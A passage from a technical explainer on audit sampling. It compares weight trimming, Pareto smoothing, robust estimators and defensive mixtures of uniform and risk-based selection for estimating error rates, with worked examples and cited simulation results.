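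These results offer little support for trimming weights in a risk-based audit, which would remove 88% of the weight in the example. The audit's large weights are also there by design. When a survey deliberately samples some groups at lower rates, PIAAC's procedure trims weights within each group, so a weight counts as extreme only relative to others in its group. All low-risk reviews in the example have the same weight, so this procedure would not trim their weights.

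An organisation could treat stratum jumpers, the cases that stale records put in the wrong group, much as NAEP treats schools with outdated enrolment figures. If reviewers found that a decision in the low-risk group belonged in the high-risk group, the organisation could give it the weight of a high-risk decision, about 10.5. But each such decision would still have only about a 1 in 9,800 chance of being drawn, so the estimate would, on average, leave out almost all the errors among them.

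### Methods that let the data decide

Trimming implicitly treats the groups with the largest weights as if they had the same average outcome. Elliott's weight pooling instead considers every way of merging neighbouring groups, calculates how well each fits the data, and averages the resulting estimates according to their probability. The result approaches an unweighted estimate if the groups look alike, and the original weights remain almost unchanged if they clearly differ.

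Elliott tested this with samples of 100 and 500, in which the largest weight was 13.9 times the average, and varied how much outcomes differed within groups. When outcomes varied widely within groups, a fixed cap of three times the average reduced the root mean squared error by about a third compared with full weighting. When outcomes varied little within groups and the group averages differed, the same cap made the error up to 416 times as large, and none of its 95% intervals contained the true value. The three versions of pooling had between 0.70 and 1.17 times the error of full weighting. *Model Averaging Methods for Weight Trimming in Generalized Linear Regression Models* (Elliott, 2009) later extended the method to outcomes such as yes-or-no verdicts.

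Pooling would do little for the worked example, because there are only two groups to merge. If low-risk decisions were wrong as often as high-risk ones, only about one audit in 38,000 would find no errors in 100 low-risk reviews. The method would therefore give the merged version little probability and keep the weights close to 9,800. Pooling could help more with many score bands, where neighbouring low-risk bands have different weights but similar error rates.

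Pareto smoothing, the method of Vehtari and colleagues, reshapes the largest weights instead of cutting them all to the same value. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to at most the top fifth of the weights. It then replaces them with evenly spaced values from the fitted curve, capped at the largest original weight. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that a value above 0.5 for the curve's shape parameter, $\hat{k}$, indicates infinite variance. Vehtari and colleagues found the smoothed estimates usable for $\hat{k}$ up to about 0.7 in large samples.

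In one set of 1,000 simulations, smoothing always had a lower root mean squared error than the original weights. It also had a lower error than Ionides's cap, except at some sample sizes in one setting. According to an earlier version of the paper (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015), one enormous weight raises the average, and with it the cap, so other large weights are not trimmed. Smoothing is less sensitive than the cap to a single weight.

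Pareto smoothing suits simulations in which nobody knows how large the weights might become, but in an audit the organisation sets the weights itself. In the example, smoothing would use the 134 largest weights, which are 100 copies of 9,800 and 34 copies of 10.5, and no smooth curve describes those well. A continuous risk score, such as Pinterest's, would produce a more suitable range of weights, but smoothing would still reduce the influence of some errors that the score had missed.

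Other methods limit the influence of individual cases on the estimate, whatever their weights. Winsorisation caps each case's weight multiplied by its outcome. For a count of errors, this is the same as trimming and dropping the excess, but in an audit of money lost it would also restrain a costly error with a moderate weight. Chen and colleagues describe a more refined method by Beaumont, Haziza and Ruiz-Gazen. It measures a case's influence by its conditional bias, which is how far the average estimate lies from the truth over all samples that contain the case. The robust estimate then subtracts half the sum of the smallest and largest estimated influences:

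$$\hat{T}_R = \hat{T} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\hat{B}_{\min}+\hat{B}_{\max}\right).$$

This correction minimizes the largest remaining influence. If the audit finds one low-risk error, that error's influence is about 9,800 and the smallest influence is about −100, so the estimate falls from 11,800 to about 6,950.

The correction never exceeds about half of one large weight, however many low-risk errors the reviewers find, whereas trimming discounts every one of them. At a low-risk error rate of 0.1%, the robust estimate averages about 2,500 errors, with a root mean squared error of about 1,800, so it is less biased than the trimmed estimate but less stable. At 1%, it averages about 8,750 when the true total is 11,800. Its root mean squared error is about 8,700, slightly below the trimmed estimate's, and its bias is about a third as large. In the simulations of Chen and colleagues, robust versions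 usually performed about the same as the originals. Where they differed, mostly in settings with outliers, the robust versions tended to have more bias but less total error.

When an audit finds no low-risk error, however, the robust correction changes the estimate by only about four errors, because no reviewed case has a large influence. Chen and colleagues encountered the same limit in one setting, where only 0.5% of the population were outliers and about 37% of the samples of 200 therefore contained none. Weighted estimates from those samples were too low, and the intervals often missed the true value. Their best method overall, which predicts outcomes for unsampled cases from a curve fitted to the selection probabilities, apparently failed in that setting for the same reason.

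## How does mixing in uniform selection limit the weights?

Capping weights after the draw discounts the errors that the risk score missed. An organisation can instead keep the weights small from the start by selecting a fixed share of its reviews uniformly and the rest by risk, which statisticians call a defensive mixture. Every decision then has a reasonable chance of review whatever its score, and the estimate stays unbiased.

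Tim Hesterberg developed the method for computer simulation in 1987 and 1988, while working on a model of how much oil a large electric utility should keep in stock. In *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, Hesterberg (1995) presented it as an answer to a textbook warning that weighted sampling is risky in complicated problems because nobody can be sure they have chosen a good selection rule.

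### The two guarantees

Let $\lambda$ be the uniform share, the fraction of the review budget that goes to uniform selection, and let $r_i$ be the chance that a single risk-based draw picks decision $i$. A single draw from the mixture picks it with probability

$$q_i = \frac{\lambda}{N} + (1-\lambda)\,r_i.$$

Over $n$ draws, the decision's weight is $1/(nq_i)$. The risk-based part of $q_i$ can't be negative, so $q_i$ is at least $\lambda/N$, and therefore

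$$\frac{1}{nq_i} \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{N}{n}.$$

Here $N/n$ is the weight every decision would have under uniform selection, 500 in the worked example. If half the reviews are selected uniformly, no weight can exceed 1,000. The limit doesn't depend on $r_i$, so it holds however bad the risk score is, even if the risk-based rule gives some decisions no chance of selection.

The second guarantee concerns the variance of the ratio estimate. In large samples,

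$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{R}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(y_i-\bar{y})^2}{N^2 q_i} \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}{n},$$

where the last step replaces each $q_i$ with its smallest possible value, $\lambda/N$. The variance is therefore at most $1/\lambda$ times that of uniform selection with the same number of reviews. This limit is also the variance of a uniform sample of $\lambda n$ reviews. Adding the risk-based reviews thus can't make the ratio estimate less precise than the uniform reviews would have been alone.

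The plain weighted estimate has a weaker guarantee, which He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, trace to Hesterberg's 1988 thesis:

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{\hat{T}}{N}\right) \le \frac{1}{\lambda n}\left(\bar{y}(1-\bar{y}) + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{y}^2\right).$$

The extra term arises because the sum of the sampled weights varies from draw to draw. If every decision were wrong, the ratio estimate would be exactly 100% in every sample, while the weighted estimate would vary with the weights. The term has little effect when errors are rare, and it raises the limit by only 0.15% in the example. If half of all decisions were wrong, the limit at $\lambda = 0.5$ would be three times the variance of uniform selection instead of twice.

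In these formulas, each review is a separate draw. He and Owen note that fixing how many draws come from each route can lower the variance but never raise it.

The limits also apply when the organisation learns its risk-based rule from past reviews, provided that it fixes the rule before the draw. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) gives an error bound for such learned rules. A larger defensive share reduces the bound's term for error in the learned rule but increases another term.

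### The example with half the reviews uniform

Suppose the organisation selects 1,000 decisions uniformly and 1,000 by its original plan. The uniform half contains about 20 high-risk and 980 low-risk decisions, and the other half contains 950 high-risk and 50 low-risk decisions. The total is about 970 high-risk and 1,030 low-risk reviews. A low-risk review now has a weight of 980,000 / 1,030, or about 951, and a high-risk review has a weight of about 21.

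| | Original audit | Half uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk reviews | 1,900 | 970 | about 40 |
| Low-risk reviews | 100 | 1,030 | about 1,960 |
| Largest weight | 9,800 | 951 | 500 |
| Errors found, on average | 190 | 98 | 6 |
| Standard deviation, low-risk error rate 0.1% | 3,100 | 980 | 1,220 |
| Standard deviation, low-risk error rate 1% | 9,750 | 3,040 | 2,410 |
| Standard deviation, low-risk error rate 5% | 21,400 | 6,650 | 4,910 |

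At the true low-risk error rate of 0.1%, the mixed audit is more precise than either other audit. It is as informative as about 3,080 uniform reviews and still catches half as many errors as the original audit.

In the last two rows, the score is much worse than the organisation believes. The mixed audit is then somewhat less precise than the uniform one, but its standard deviation can be at most √2 (about 1.4) times as large. The original audit's standard deviation is more than four times the uniform audit's.

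Mixing also improves estimates of quantities unrelated to risk. The original 2,000 reviews estimated the share of decisions about customers over 65 only as precisely as 104 uniformly selected reviews would, while the mixed sample estimates it as precisely as about 1,070 would.

### Hesterberg's experiments

Hesterberg tested the method on a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The rare event was a value above 2.326, which has a probability of 1%. Pure importance sampling, the counterpart of purely risk-based selection, shifted the curve to centre on 2.326, so about half the draws produced the event. The two mixtures took 10% and 50% of their draws from the original curve and the rest from the shifted one. Hesterberg also used the same draws to estimate the distribution's average and the 99% probability of a value of 2.326 or less.

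Each sample had 40 draws, and Hesterberg repeated the experiment 2,000 times. The table shows each mean squared error divided by that of ordinary sampling, so figures below one are improvements.

| Quantity | Estimate | No mixing | 10% mixture | 50% mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rare event | Weighted | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the rare event | Ratio | 1.7 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
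| Probability of no event | Weighted | 18,000 | 230 | 24 |
| Probability of no event | Ratio | 1.7 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Average | Weighted | 660 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Average | Ratio | 27 | 4.6 | 1.3 |

Pure importance sampling worked very well for the quantity it was designed for, the weighted estimate of the rare event. A 10% mixture worked almost as well, raising the mean squared error from 0.068 to 0.075 (in squared percentage points). The weighted estimate of the average was hundreds of times worse under pure importance sampling than under ordinary sampling, but only about four times worse with the 10% mixture. The mixture also improved the ratio estimate of the rare event, from worse than ordinary sampling to about ten times better.

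The 10% mixture only partly improved the weighted estimate of the 99% probability, which was still 230 times worse than under ordinary sampling. The extra term in the weighted estimate's guarantee accounts for this. An organisation that wants to report the share of *correct* decisions can avoid the problem by estimating the share of errors and subtracting it from 100%.

The figure of 660 for the average is too low. According to Hesterberg's exact calculation, pure importance sampling multiplies the variance by 1,433. The draws with the largest weights are so rare that even 2,000 repetitions included too few of them, just as most audits under the original plan contain no low-risk error.

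The oil model was a harder test. The original had about 900 random inputs, and Hesterberg used a simplified version in which the chance of running out of oil was about 0.3%, close to the error rate in the worked example. Half of the 500 draws came from the ordinary distribution. The better of two designs was about 200 times as efficient as ordinary simulation for estimating the average cost of a shortage. Hesterberg reports that without the mixture, the weighted estimate would have been 3,000 times worse than ordinary simulation for quantities unrelated to shortages. With the mixture, the ratio estimate was at least 83% as efficient as ordinary simulation for every quantity, compared with the guaranteed 50%. The weighted estimate was still poor for some quantities, and was only 7% as efficient as ordinary simulation for the December oil stock.

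### Combining the two routes of selection

A mixed audit has two routes into the sample, and a decision's weight must reflect both. Let $\pi_i^U$ be the chance that the uniform draw picks decision $i$ and $\pi_i^R$ the chance that the risk-based draw picks it. If the draws are independent and each is made without replacement, the decision stays out of the sample only if both miss it, so

$$\pi_i = 1-(1-\pi_i^U)(1-\pi_i^R) = \pi_i^U + \pi_i^R - \pi_i^U\pi_i^R.$$

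*On combining independent probability samples* (Grafström, Ekström and colleagues, 2019) gives this formula for any two independent samples from the same population. In the example, $\pi_i^U$ is 0.001 for every decision, and $\pi_i^R$ is 0.0475 for a high-risk decision and about 0.00005 for a low-risk one. The combined weights are again about 21 and 951. A decision's combined chance of selection is never below its uniform chance, so its weight still can't exceed 1,000.

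The two draws will sometimes pick the same decision. The expected number of duplicates is the sum of $\pi_i^U\pi_i^R$ over all decisions, which is exactly one in the example. Reviewers check a duplicated decision once, and the estimate counts it once with weight $1/\pi_i$. Grafström and colleagues also describe counting it twice, which makes every weight $1/(\pi_i^U+\pi_i^R)$. Both methods are unbiased, but an organisation has to use one consistently, and counting once requires identifiers that reveal the duplicates.

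For every reviewed decision, the organisation has to know the chance of selection by each route, including the route that did not select it. It must therefore keep the risk scores of the uniformly selected decisions and a record of the rule that turned scores into probabilities.

Weighting each case only by the route that selected it, and then averaging the two halves' estimates, is unbiased but doesn't limit the weights in the same way. A low-risk error from the uniform half would add 500 to the average, while one from the risk-based half would add 9,800, as in the original audit. The standard deviation would be about 2,360 instead of 980. Owen attributes the higher variance to the shape of the function $1/x$, since averaging two selection chances and then inverting the result gives a smaller weight than inverting each and then averaging. *Improving Population Monte Carlo* (2016) states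 the general result that, with a fixed number of draws from each route, weighting by the whole mixture never gives a higher variance than weighting by the route alone.

Giving more influence to whichever half looks more precise is even worse. In 95% of audits, the 50 low-risk reviews in the risk-based half would find no errors. The estimate from that half would then be about 2,000 errors with a standard error of about 190, while the uniform half's standard error would typically be about 1,700. Weighting by apparent precision would give the risk-based half about 99% of the influence, so the combined estimate would again be about 2,000.

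Grafström and colleagues show that this bias is common when most cases have a value of zero. They simulated a population in which 10% of the values were nonzero and found a correlation of 0.974 between the estimates and their estimated variances. More samples can make the bias worse. In their simplest example, the true value is 1.5, but the combined estimate averages about 1.42 with two samples and 1.39 with three.

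The organisation could also estimate the error rate from the uniform half alone and use the other half only to catch errors. This is simple and valid, but it leaves the 1,000 risk-selected reviews out of the estimate. The uniform half finds about three errors on average, and the resulting estimate has a standard deviation of about 1,720 and three times the variance of the combined estimate. *Estimation methods on multiple sampling frames in two-stage sampling designs* uses simulations of surveys that combine two samples to show that a simple estimate can still be the better choice in some settings, even when it ignores part of the data. In an audit, the uniform half is the safe choice if reviewers picked the risky cases by judgement, because those cases' chances of selection are then unknown.

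### Floors, minimum numbers and added constants

A probability floor also limits the weights. The organisation sets a minimum inclusion probability, raises every decision below it to that level, and takes the extra reviews from the decisions above it. In the example, a floor of 1 in 1,000 requires 980 low-risk reviews and leaves 1,020 for the high-risk group. The largest weight is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 1,010, almost the same as with the mixture. With a continuous risk score, a floor gives all the lowest-scoring decisions the same chance of review, whereas a mixture still favours the riskier ones among them. The mixture also contains a uniform sample that the organisation can analyse separately.

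A minimum number of reviews per group limits the weights in the same way if it is proportional to the size of the group. A flat minimum of 30 reviews would be ample for a group of a few thousand decisions, but it would allow a weight of almost 33,000 in the low-risk group.

Adding a tiny constant to the risk score, as Pinterest does, keeps every chance above zero but may barely limit the weights. If selection is proportional to $s_i+\epsilon$, where $s_i$ is the score, $\epsilon$ the constant and $\bar{s}$ the average score, then

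$$\frac{s_i+\epsilon}{\sum_j (s_j+\epsilon)} = \frac{\lambda}{N} + (1-\lambda)\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\epsilon}{\bar{s}+\epsilon}.$$

The rule is therefore equivalent to a defensive mixture, and its uniform share depends on how the constant compares with the average score. Suppose high-risk decisions have a score of one, low-risk decisions have a score of zero, and the average is 0.02. A constant of 0.0001 gives a uniform share of 0.5% and a largest weight of about 100,000. A uniform share of one half would require a constant of 0.02, equal to the average score.

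The original audit can also be treated as a mix, with 5.1% of the review budget assigned to uniform selection and the rest to the high-risk group. That uniform share would provide the audit's 100 low-risk reviews. Dividing the uniform weight of 500 by 0.051 gives the low-risk weight of 9,800.

Li and colleagues treat the mixture as one of several paths from risk-based to uniform selection. Another is the geometric path, which makes the chance of selection proportional to

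$$(\pi_i^R)^{1-\rho}\,(\pi^U)^{\rho},$$

where both rules use the full budget and $\rho$ runs from zero (risk-based) to one (uniform). Halfway along this path, the example would have about 767 high-risk and 1,233 low-risk reviews, with a standard deviation of about 910, slightly better than the mixture's. However, a decision with no chance under the risk-based rule still has none anywhere on the path before its uniform end. The geometric path therefore lacks the mixture's guarantee.

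### Preserving the benefit of a good score

Both guarantees compare the mixture with uniform selection, so they don't limit how much precision the organisation could lose by diluting a very good risk-based rule. In the ideal case, Koop's plan for Basu's elephants always gives the exact total, but the estimate would vary if the owner chose some elephants uniformly and weighted them by the mixture. *Two-Stage Importance Sampling With Mixture Proposals* (Li, Tan and Chen, 2013) reports that Owen and Zhou showed in 2000 that mixing can reduce efficiency by several orders of magnitude when the original rule is nearly perfect.

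Owen and Zhou's remedy uses control variates, which are quantities whose true totals are already known. If a sample overestimates a known total, the statistician can correct the unknown one accordingly. In a mixed audit, the selection probabilities themselves can serve this purpose, because the risk-based chances $r_i$ add up to one over all decisions. With $t$ numbering the draws, the corrected estimate is

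$$\hat{T}_\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{y_t-\beta r_t}{q_t} + \beta.$$

On average, the correction subtracts $\beta$ and adds it back, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\beta$. If the outcome is proportional to the risk-based chance, as in Koop's ideal case, the right $\beta$ makes every term in the sum zero and the estimate equals the true total. In practice, the organisation finds $\beta$ by regressing $y_t/q_t$ on $r_t/q_t-1$, and the intercept is the estimate. Estimating $\beta$ from the same data introduces a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

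With the best $\beta$, He and Owen prove that

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{T}_\beta) \le \min\left(\frac{\sigma_U^2}{\lambda n},\; \frac{\sigma_R^2}{(1-\lambda)n}\right),$$

where $\sigma_U^2$ and $\sigma_R^2$ are the variances of a single-draw estimate under uniform and risk-based selection. The combined audit is then at least as precise as the better of its two parts would be alone, and the organisation doesn't need to know which part that is.

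The correction helps little in counting rare errors. In the worked example it changes nothing, because the organisation fixes the number of reviews in each group and the sample already matches the known totals. Hesterberg also found that this kind of regression correction does little to improve estimates of small probabilities. Like calibration, it could help more in an audit of money lost, if selection follows a good prediction of the loss.

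A single audit often has to provide many estimates, each with its own best $\beta$. Hua, Grittmann and Slusallek (2023), in *Revisiting controlled mixture sampling for rendering applications*, dealt with the same problem in computer graphics, where a program estimates the light at millions of points. They shared coefficients among nearby points and produced images of two test scenes 1.5 and 1.9 times as fast as a standard method. With shared coefficients, the guarantee held only on average, not for every point. An organisation that reports separate error rates for dozens of decision types would face a similar choice, since it would rarely find enough errors of each type to estimate separate coefficients.

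### Errors that remain hard to find

Mixing limits how much one low-risk error can distort the estimate, but such errors are still hard to find. The mixed audit reviews 1,030 low-risk decisions and finds only one error among them on average.

| Low-risk errors found | Share of audits | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 2,000 |
| 1 | 37% | 2,950 |
| 2 | 19% | 3,900 |
| 3 or more | 9% | 4,850 or more |

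The estimate now moves in steps of 951 instead of 9,800, and the most common result is close to the true total of 2,980. But more than a third of audits still find none of the low-risk errors, and their estimates are a third too low. The usual 95% confidence interval contains the true total in only about 64% of audits, so the organisation still needs one of the more cautious intervals.

The organisation would need about 3,000 low-risk reviews to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error among them. It would need about 100,000 reviews to find the 100 errors that Liu recommends for a relative error of 20%. Studying why the score misses errors is even harder, because one or two examples from an audit are too few to show much of a pattern.

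## How large should the uniform share be?

The mixed audit in the worked example selected half of its reviews uniformly, a share chosen for convenience, and was more precise than either of the designs it combined. A larger uniform share means fewer errors caught, because each uniformly selected review could have gone to a risky decision instead. The table shows this trade-off for 2,000 reviews when uniform selection is mixed into the original plan. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the estimated number of errors at two possible error rates in the low-risk group.

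| Uniform share (λ) | High-risk reviews | Low-risk reviews | Largest weight | Errors found, on average | Standard deviation, low-risk rate 0.1% | Standard deviation, low-risk rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,900 | 100 | 9,800 | 190 | 3,100 | 9,750 |
| 0.1 | 1,714 | 286 | 3,430 | 172 | 1,840 | 5,770 |
| 0.3 | 1,342 | 658 | 1,490 | 135 | 1,220 | 3,800 |
| 0.5 | 970 | 1,030 | 951 | 98 | 980 | 3,040 |
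| 0.85 | 319 | 1,681 | 583 | 34 | 825 | 2,400 |
| Simple uniform selection | about 40 | about 1,960 | 500 | 6 | 1,220 | 2,410 |

(The errors found assume a low-risk rate of 0.1%.)

At the true low-risk rate of 0.1%, a uniform share of 0.3 gives the same precision as simple uniform selection and finds more than 20 times as many errors. The most precise share, about 0.85, gives nearly the split that the square-root rule recommends, and so finds few errors.

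Each additional tenth of the budget that goes to uniform selection reduces the number of errors found by about 18, while the gain in precision shrinks quickly. The first tenth lowers the standard deviation by about 1,260 errors. Going from 0.5 to 0.85 lowers it by only about 160, and reviewers catch 64 fewer errors. Any share between 0.6 and 0.95 gives a standard deviation within about 11% of the lowest possible, so an organisation that cares about catching errors has little reason to go as high as 0.85.

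### The best share depends on what the score misses

The organisation can calculate the figure of 0.85 only if it already knows the low-risk error rate, which it is trying to measure. The next table gives the share that produces the most precise estimate at other low-risk error rates, with the high-risk rate still at 10%.

| Low-risk error rate | Errors in the low-risk group | Most precise uniform share |
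|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 0.31 |
| 0.01% | 98 | 0.61 |
| 0.1% | 980 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 9,800 | 0.96 |

A rough estimate of the rate is enough, because the best split depends on its square root. If the true rate were half or double the assumed 0.1%, the best share would be 0.79 or 0.89, and 0.85 would work almost as well. An error of a factor of a thousand would matter, and an overconfident score can easily be that far off for decisions it rates as safe.

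### The rule of thumb

Hesterberg generally used a uniform share between 0.1 and 0.5, based on experience with simulations and the finding that results depend little on the share unless it is close to zero. Hesterberg recommends the upper part of the range for hard problems where the targeted distribution is a poor match for the ideal one, for simulations that estimate many quantities at once, and for the ratio estimate. A smaller share suits a simulation that mainly estimates one small probability, and in favourable cases the weighted estimate works without a uniform share.

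The worked example is more sensitive than that to the uniform share. Its variance is 3.5 times as large at a share of 0.1 as at 0.5. For precision alone, a share between 0.1 and 0.5 would be right if the low-risk group contained between 1 and about 40 errors, but it contains 980.

The difference comes from the organisation's starting plan. Hesterberg added the ordinary distribution as insurance to one built to make the estimate precise. The original audit plan was built to catch errors, and it reviews far too few low-risk decisions for a precise estimate, even if the score is accurate. Uniform selection therefore has to correct the plan as well as insure against a bad score.

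If the organisation instead started from the square-root rule, with accurate error rates, a uniform share of 0.1 would leave the standard deviation at about 825, and even a share of 0.5 would raise it only to 850. The uniform share would still protect against wrong rates. In the earlier case of an overconfident model, which put the low-risk rate at one in a million, the square-root rule alone gave a standard deviation of about 1,900. Adding a uniform share of 0.1 lowers it to about 1,490, and a share of 0.3 lowers it to about 1,120. The rule of thumb therefore gives a reasonable share for a plan designed for estimation, but if precision is the only goal, it gives too low a share for a plan designed to catch errors.

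A theoretical argument also favors a uniform share of one half. He and Owen consider mixtures of selection rules, corrected with control variates. Giving each of $J$ rules an equal share keeps the variance within $J$ times that of the best rule used alone with the whole budget. With two rules, the variance is therefore at most twice that of the better rule. Any other split has a higher limit, because the rule with the smaller share might be the better one. He and Owen consider equal shares reasonable when there are few rules, but wasteful when there are dozens and only one or two are good.

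### Estimating the best share from a pilot sample

An organisation can also review a small pilot sample first and use it to predict the variance at every possible share. Let $q_i^{(\lambda)}$ be the chance that a single draw from the mixture picks decision $i$, and let $q_i^{(0)}$ be its chance in a single pilot draw. With $m$ pilot reviews, numbered by $t$, the estimate is

$$\hat{V}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \frac{y_t}{q_t^{(\lambda)}\,q_t^{(0)}}.$$

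On average this equals $\sum_i y_i/q_i^{(\lambda)}$, the only part of the variance of a single-draw estimate that depends on the share. The organisation calculates it for a range of shares and picks the share that gives the lowest value.

He and Owen prove that the variance is a convex function of the mixing shares. Each $q_i^{(\lambda)}$ is linear in $\lambda$, the reciprocal of a positive linear function is convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex. A search therefore cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is higher than the global one. The same holds if the organisation wants one share for several estimates and minimises either a weighted sum of their variances or the largest weighted variance among them.

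He and Owen tested the pilot method on two simulation problems, repeating each 5,000 times with 10,000 pilot draws per run. The first problem involved a function with a sharp spike and 51 distributions to choose from. Optimising the shares lowered the variance by a factor of 19 compared with equal shares, and about half of the draws went to the defensive component, the counterpart of uniform selection. The second involved a rare event, with a probability of about 1 in 15,000, and 109 distributions. The variance fell by a factor of about 25, but the defensive component received less than 0.2% of the draws because several distributions already covered the places where the event was most likely.

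In the audit, a pilot of ordinary size has the same weakness as planning from the last audit's results. If the organisation reviews 200 cases in a pilot, half of them selected uniformly, there is a 90% chance that the roughly 103 low-risk cases among them contain no error. If they contain none, the estimated variance is lowest with no uniform selection, but a single low-risk error would raise the recommended uniform share to about 0.95. Hesterberg, who suggested choosing the share from a trial study, also warned that when a search covers very flexible designs, the one that looks best may draw only the cases already in the sample.

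He and Owen's remedy is to set a minimum for every share before optimising, and they prove that the price is small. With two rules and a minimum of $\epsilon$ for each, the minimum variance of the estimate with control variates rises by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

A minimum of 0.1 therefore adds at most 12.5% to the variance. If the low-risk group contained no errors, uniform selection would have no benefit, and a share of 0.1 would raise the standard deviation in the example from about 131 errors to 139.

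Past audits are more useful as a pilot than a few hundred new reviews. A year of monthly audits with a uniform share of one half would include about 12,400 low-risk reviews and find about 12 errors among them. That would be enough to estimate the best share fairly accurately, provided the error rate had not changed.

### Guarding against the worst plausible rate

Without such a record, the organisation can choose a low-risk error rate it would be embarrassed to miss and plan for that. Suppose it considers 1% the worst plausible rate and wants the standard deviation at that rate to be no more than a third of the true total. The total would then be 11,800 errors, and a uniform share of about 0.28 would be enough. At the actual rate of 0.1%, that audit would still find about 139 errors.

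An organisation that cares only about precision could use a uniform share of 0.79 if the low-risk rate may lie anywhere between 0.01% and 1%. Across that range, this share keeps the standard deviation within 8% of the lowest achievable value. An audit with this share finds about 45 errors.

The organisation could also choose the uniform share by considering the upper bound it would have to report if reviewers found no low-risk errors. The 95% upper bound on errors in the low-risk group would be about 10,200 with a uniform share of 0.1, 4,450 with 0.3 and 1,750 with 0.85. Someone has to judge which of these bounds would be acceptable, but calculating them doesn't require a pilot sample.

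### Robust sampling for active inference

Li and colleagues automate the choice of uniform share, including the allowance for a bad score. They work on active inference, in which people check mainly the cases where a model's predictions seem uncertain. The selection rule needs only the expected squared error of each prediction. For an audit that counts errors without predicting them, that quantity is the estimated chance of error, $\hat{e}_i$.

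Their method picks a point on a path from risk-based selection ($\rho = 0$) to uniform selection ($\rho = 1$). The path can be linear or geometric. The linear path is the defensive mixture, with $\rho$ as the uniform share.

The linear path reduces extreme weights much more than the geometric path does at the same setting. If a decision's risk-based weight is 10,000 times its uniform weight, a setting of 0.1 on the linear path reduces it to about 10 times the uniform weight. On the geometric path, the same setting reduces it to about 4,000 times, before the adjustment that keeps the budget constant. However, the geometric path preserves more of the ranking among low-scoring decisions. The choice of path matters only when the score has more than two levels. The worked example has only two groups, so both paths pass through the same splits, and a setting of 0.67 on the geometric path matches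 a uniform share of 0.85.

Given a path, the method looks for the setting that minimises the estimated variance, which means minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat{e}_i}{\pi_i^{(\rho)}}.$$

Li and colleagues prove that, if the chosen setting converges to the best one as the data grow, the variance in large samples is no higher than under either the risk-based rule or uniform selection.

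This search always returns zero if the organisation has already set its selection chances by the square-root rule, using the same estimates $\hat{e}_i$. The plan is optimal according to those estimates, so the search cannot show a need for uniform selection even if the estimates are wrong.

The min–max step deals with this by assuming that the estimates are wrong in the most damaging way. An imaginary opponent may add an amount $\epsilon_i$ to each estimated error, as long as the squares of these amounts add up to no more than $c^2$. The method then chooses

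$$\rho_{\text{robust}} = \arg\min_{\rho}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le c}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat{e}_i+\epsilon_i}{\pi_i^{(\rho)}}.$$

The opponent does the most damage by adding error in proportion to the weights. Working out the maximum gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat{e}_i}{\pi_i^{(\rho)}} + c\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\bigl(\pi_i^{(\rho)}\bigr)^2}}\right),$$

so the step amounts to a penalty on large weights, and $c$ sets its strength.

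Suppose the organisation in the example estimates the low-risk error rate at one in a million. With $c=0$, the method gives a uniform share of 0.09 and a standard deviation of about 1,900. Setting $c=1$ allows for a rate of about 0.1% throughout the low-risk group and raises the share to 0.84, almost exactly the best one. Setting $c=10$ allows for a rate of about 1% and gives a share of 0.96. The min–max step is thus a general version of planning for the worst plausible rate. In this example, a value of $c$ ten times too large or too small raises the standard deviation by only about 10%.

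Li and colleagues compared their method with uniform selection and ordinary active selection, using 500 trials for each estimate. Most experiments began with a burn-in period, in which people labelled every case to train the error model. These labels counted towards the budget.

- **Pew survey.** In estimates of the candidate's approval rate, ordinary active selection did worse than uniform selection when the burn-in was short, and better when it was long. The robust method was never worse than either. It stayed close to uniform selection after a short burn-in and moved towards active selection as the error model improved. Of three paths tested, the geometric one gave the most precise estimates, with or without the min–max step.
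- **Census data.** The goal was to estimate how income varies with age among Californians, after allowing for sex. The robust method again beat both alternatives at every burn-in size tested.
- **Text labelled by GPT-4o.** The tasks concerned political bias in articles, politeness in online requests and misinformation in headlines. Active selection followed the model's stated confidence and often gave very wide intervals. The robust method was essentially never worse than either alternative, and sometimes much better than both.

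In another artificial example, the error model underestimated error on the hard cases and overestimated it on the easy ones. With 1,400 labels, active selection was as informative as 1,213 uniform labels, and the robust method was as informative as 1,491. The robust method's 6.5% gain over uniform selection is modest, so its main benefit here was avoiding the loss from active selection.

The guarantee applies to large samples and requires the estimated errors to approach the true ones. Li and colleagues choose $c$ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on labels held back from the fitting. They warn that a poorly chosen set of allowed mistakes can push the rule too close to uniform selection or too far from it. When errors are rare, cross-validation has few of them to test against. In the example, a uniform burn-in of 500 reviews has a 61% chance of containing no low-risk error,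 in which case the held-back labels can't reveal that an estimate of almost zero is too low. An organisation would then do better to set $c$ from the worst error rate it considers plausible.

The geometric path also needs extra care because it does not limit the weights by itself. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) compares ways to audit labels from language models, including the method of Li and colleagues. The paper relies on a fixed minimum chance of review to give that method intervals that remain valid whenever the auditor stops.

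### What later studies chose

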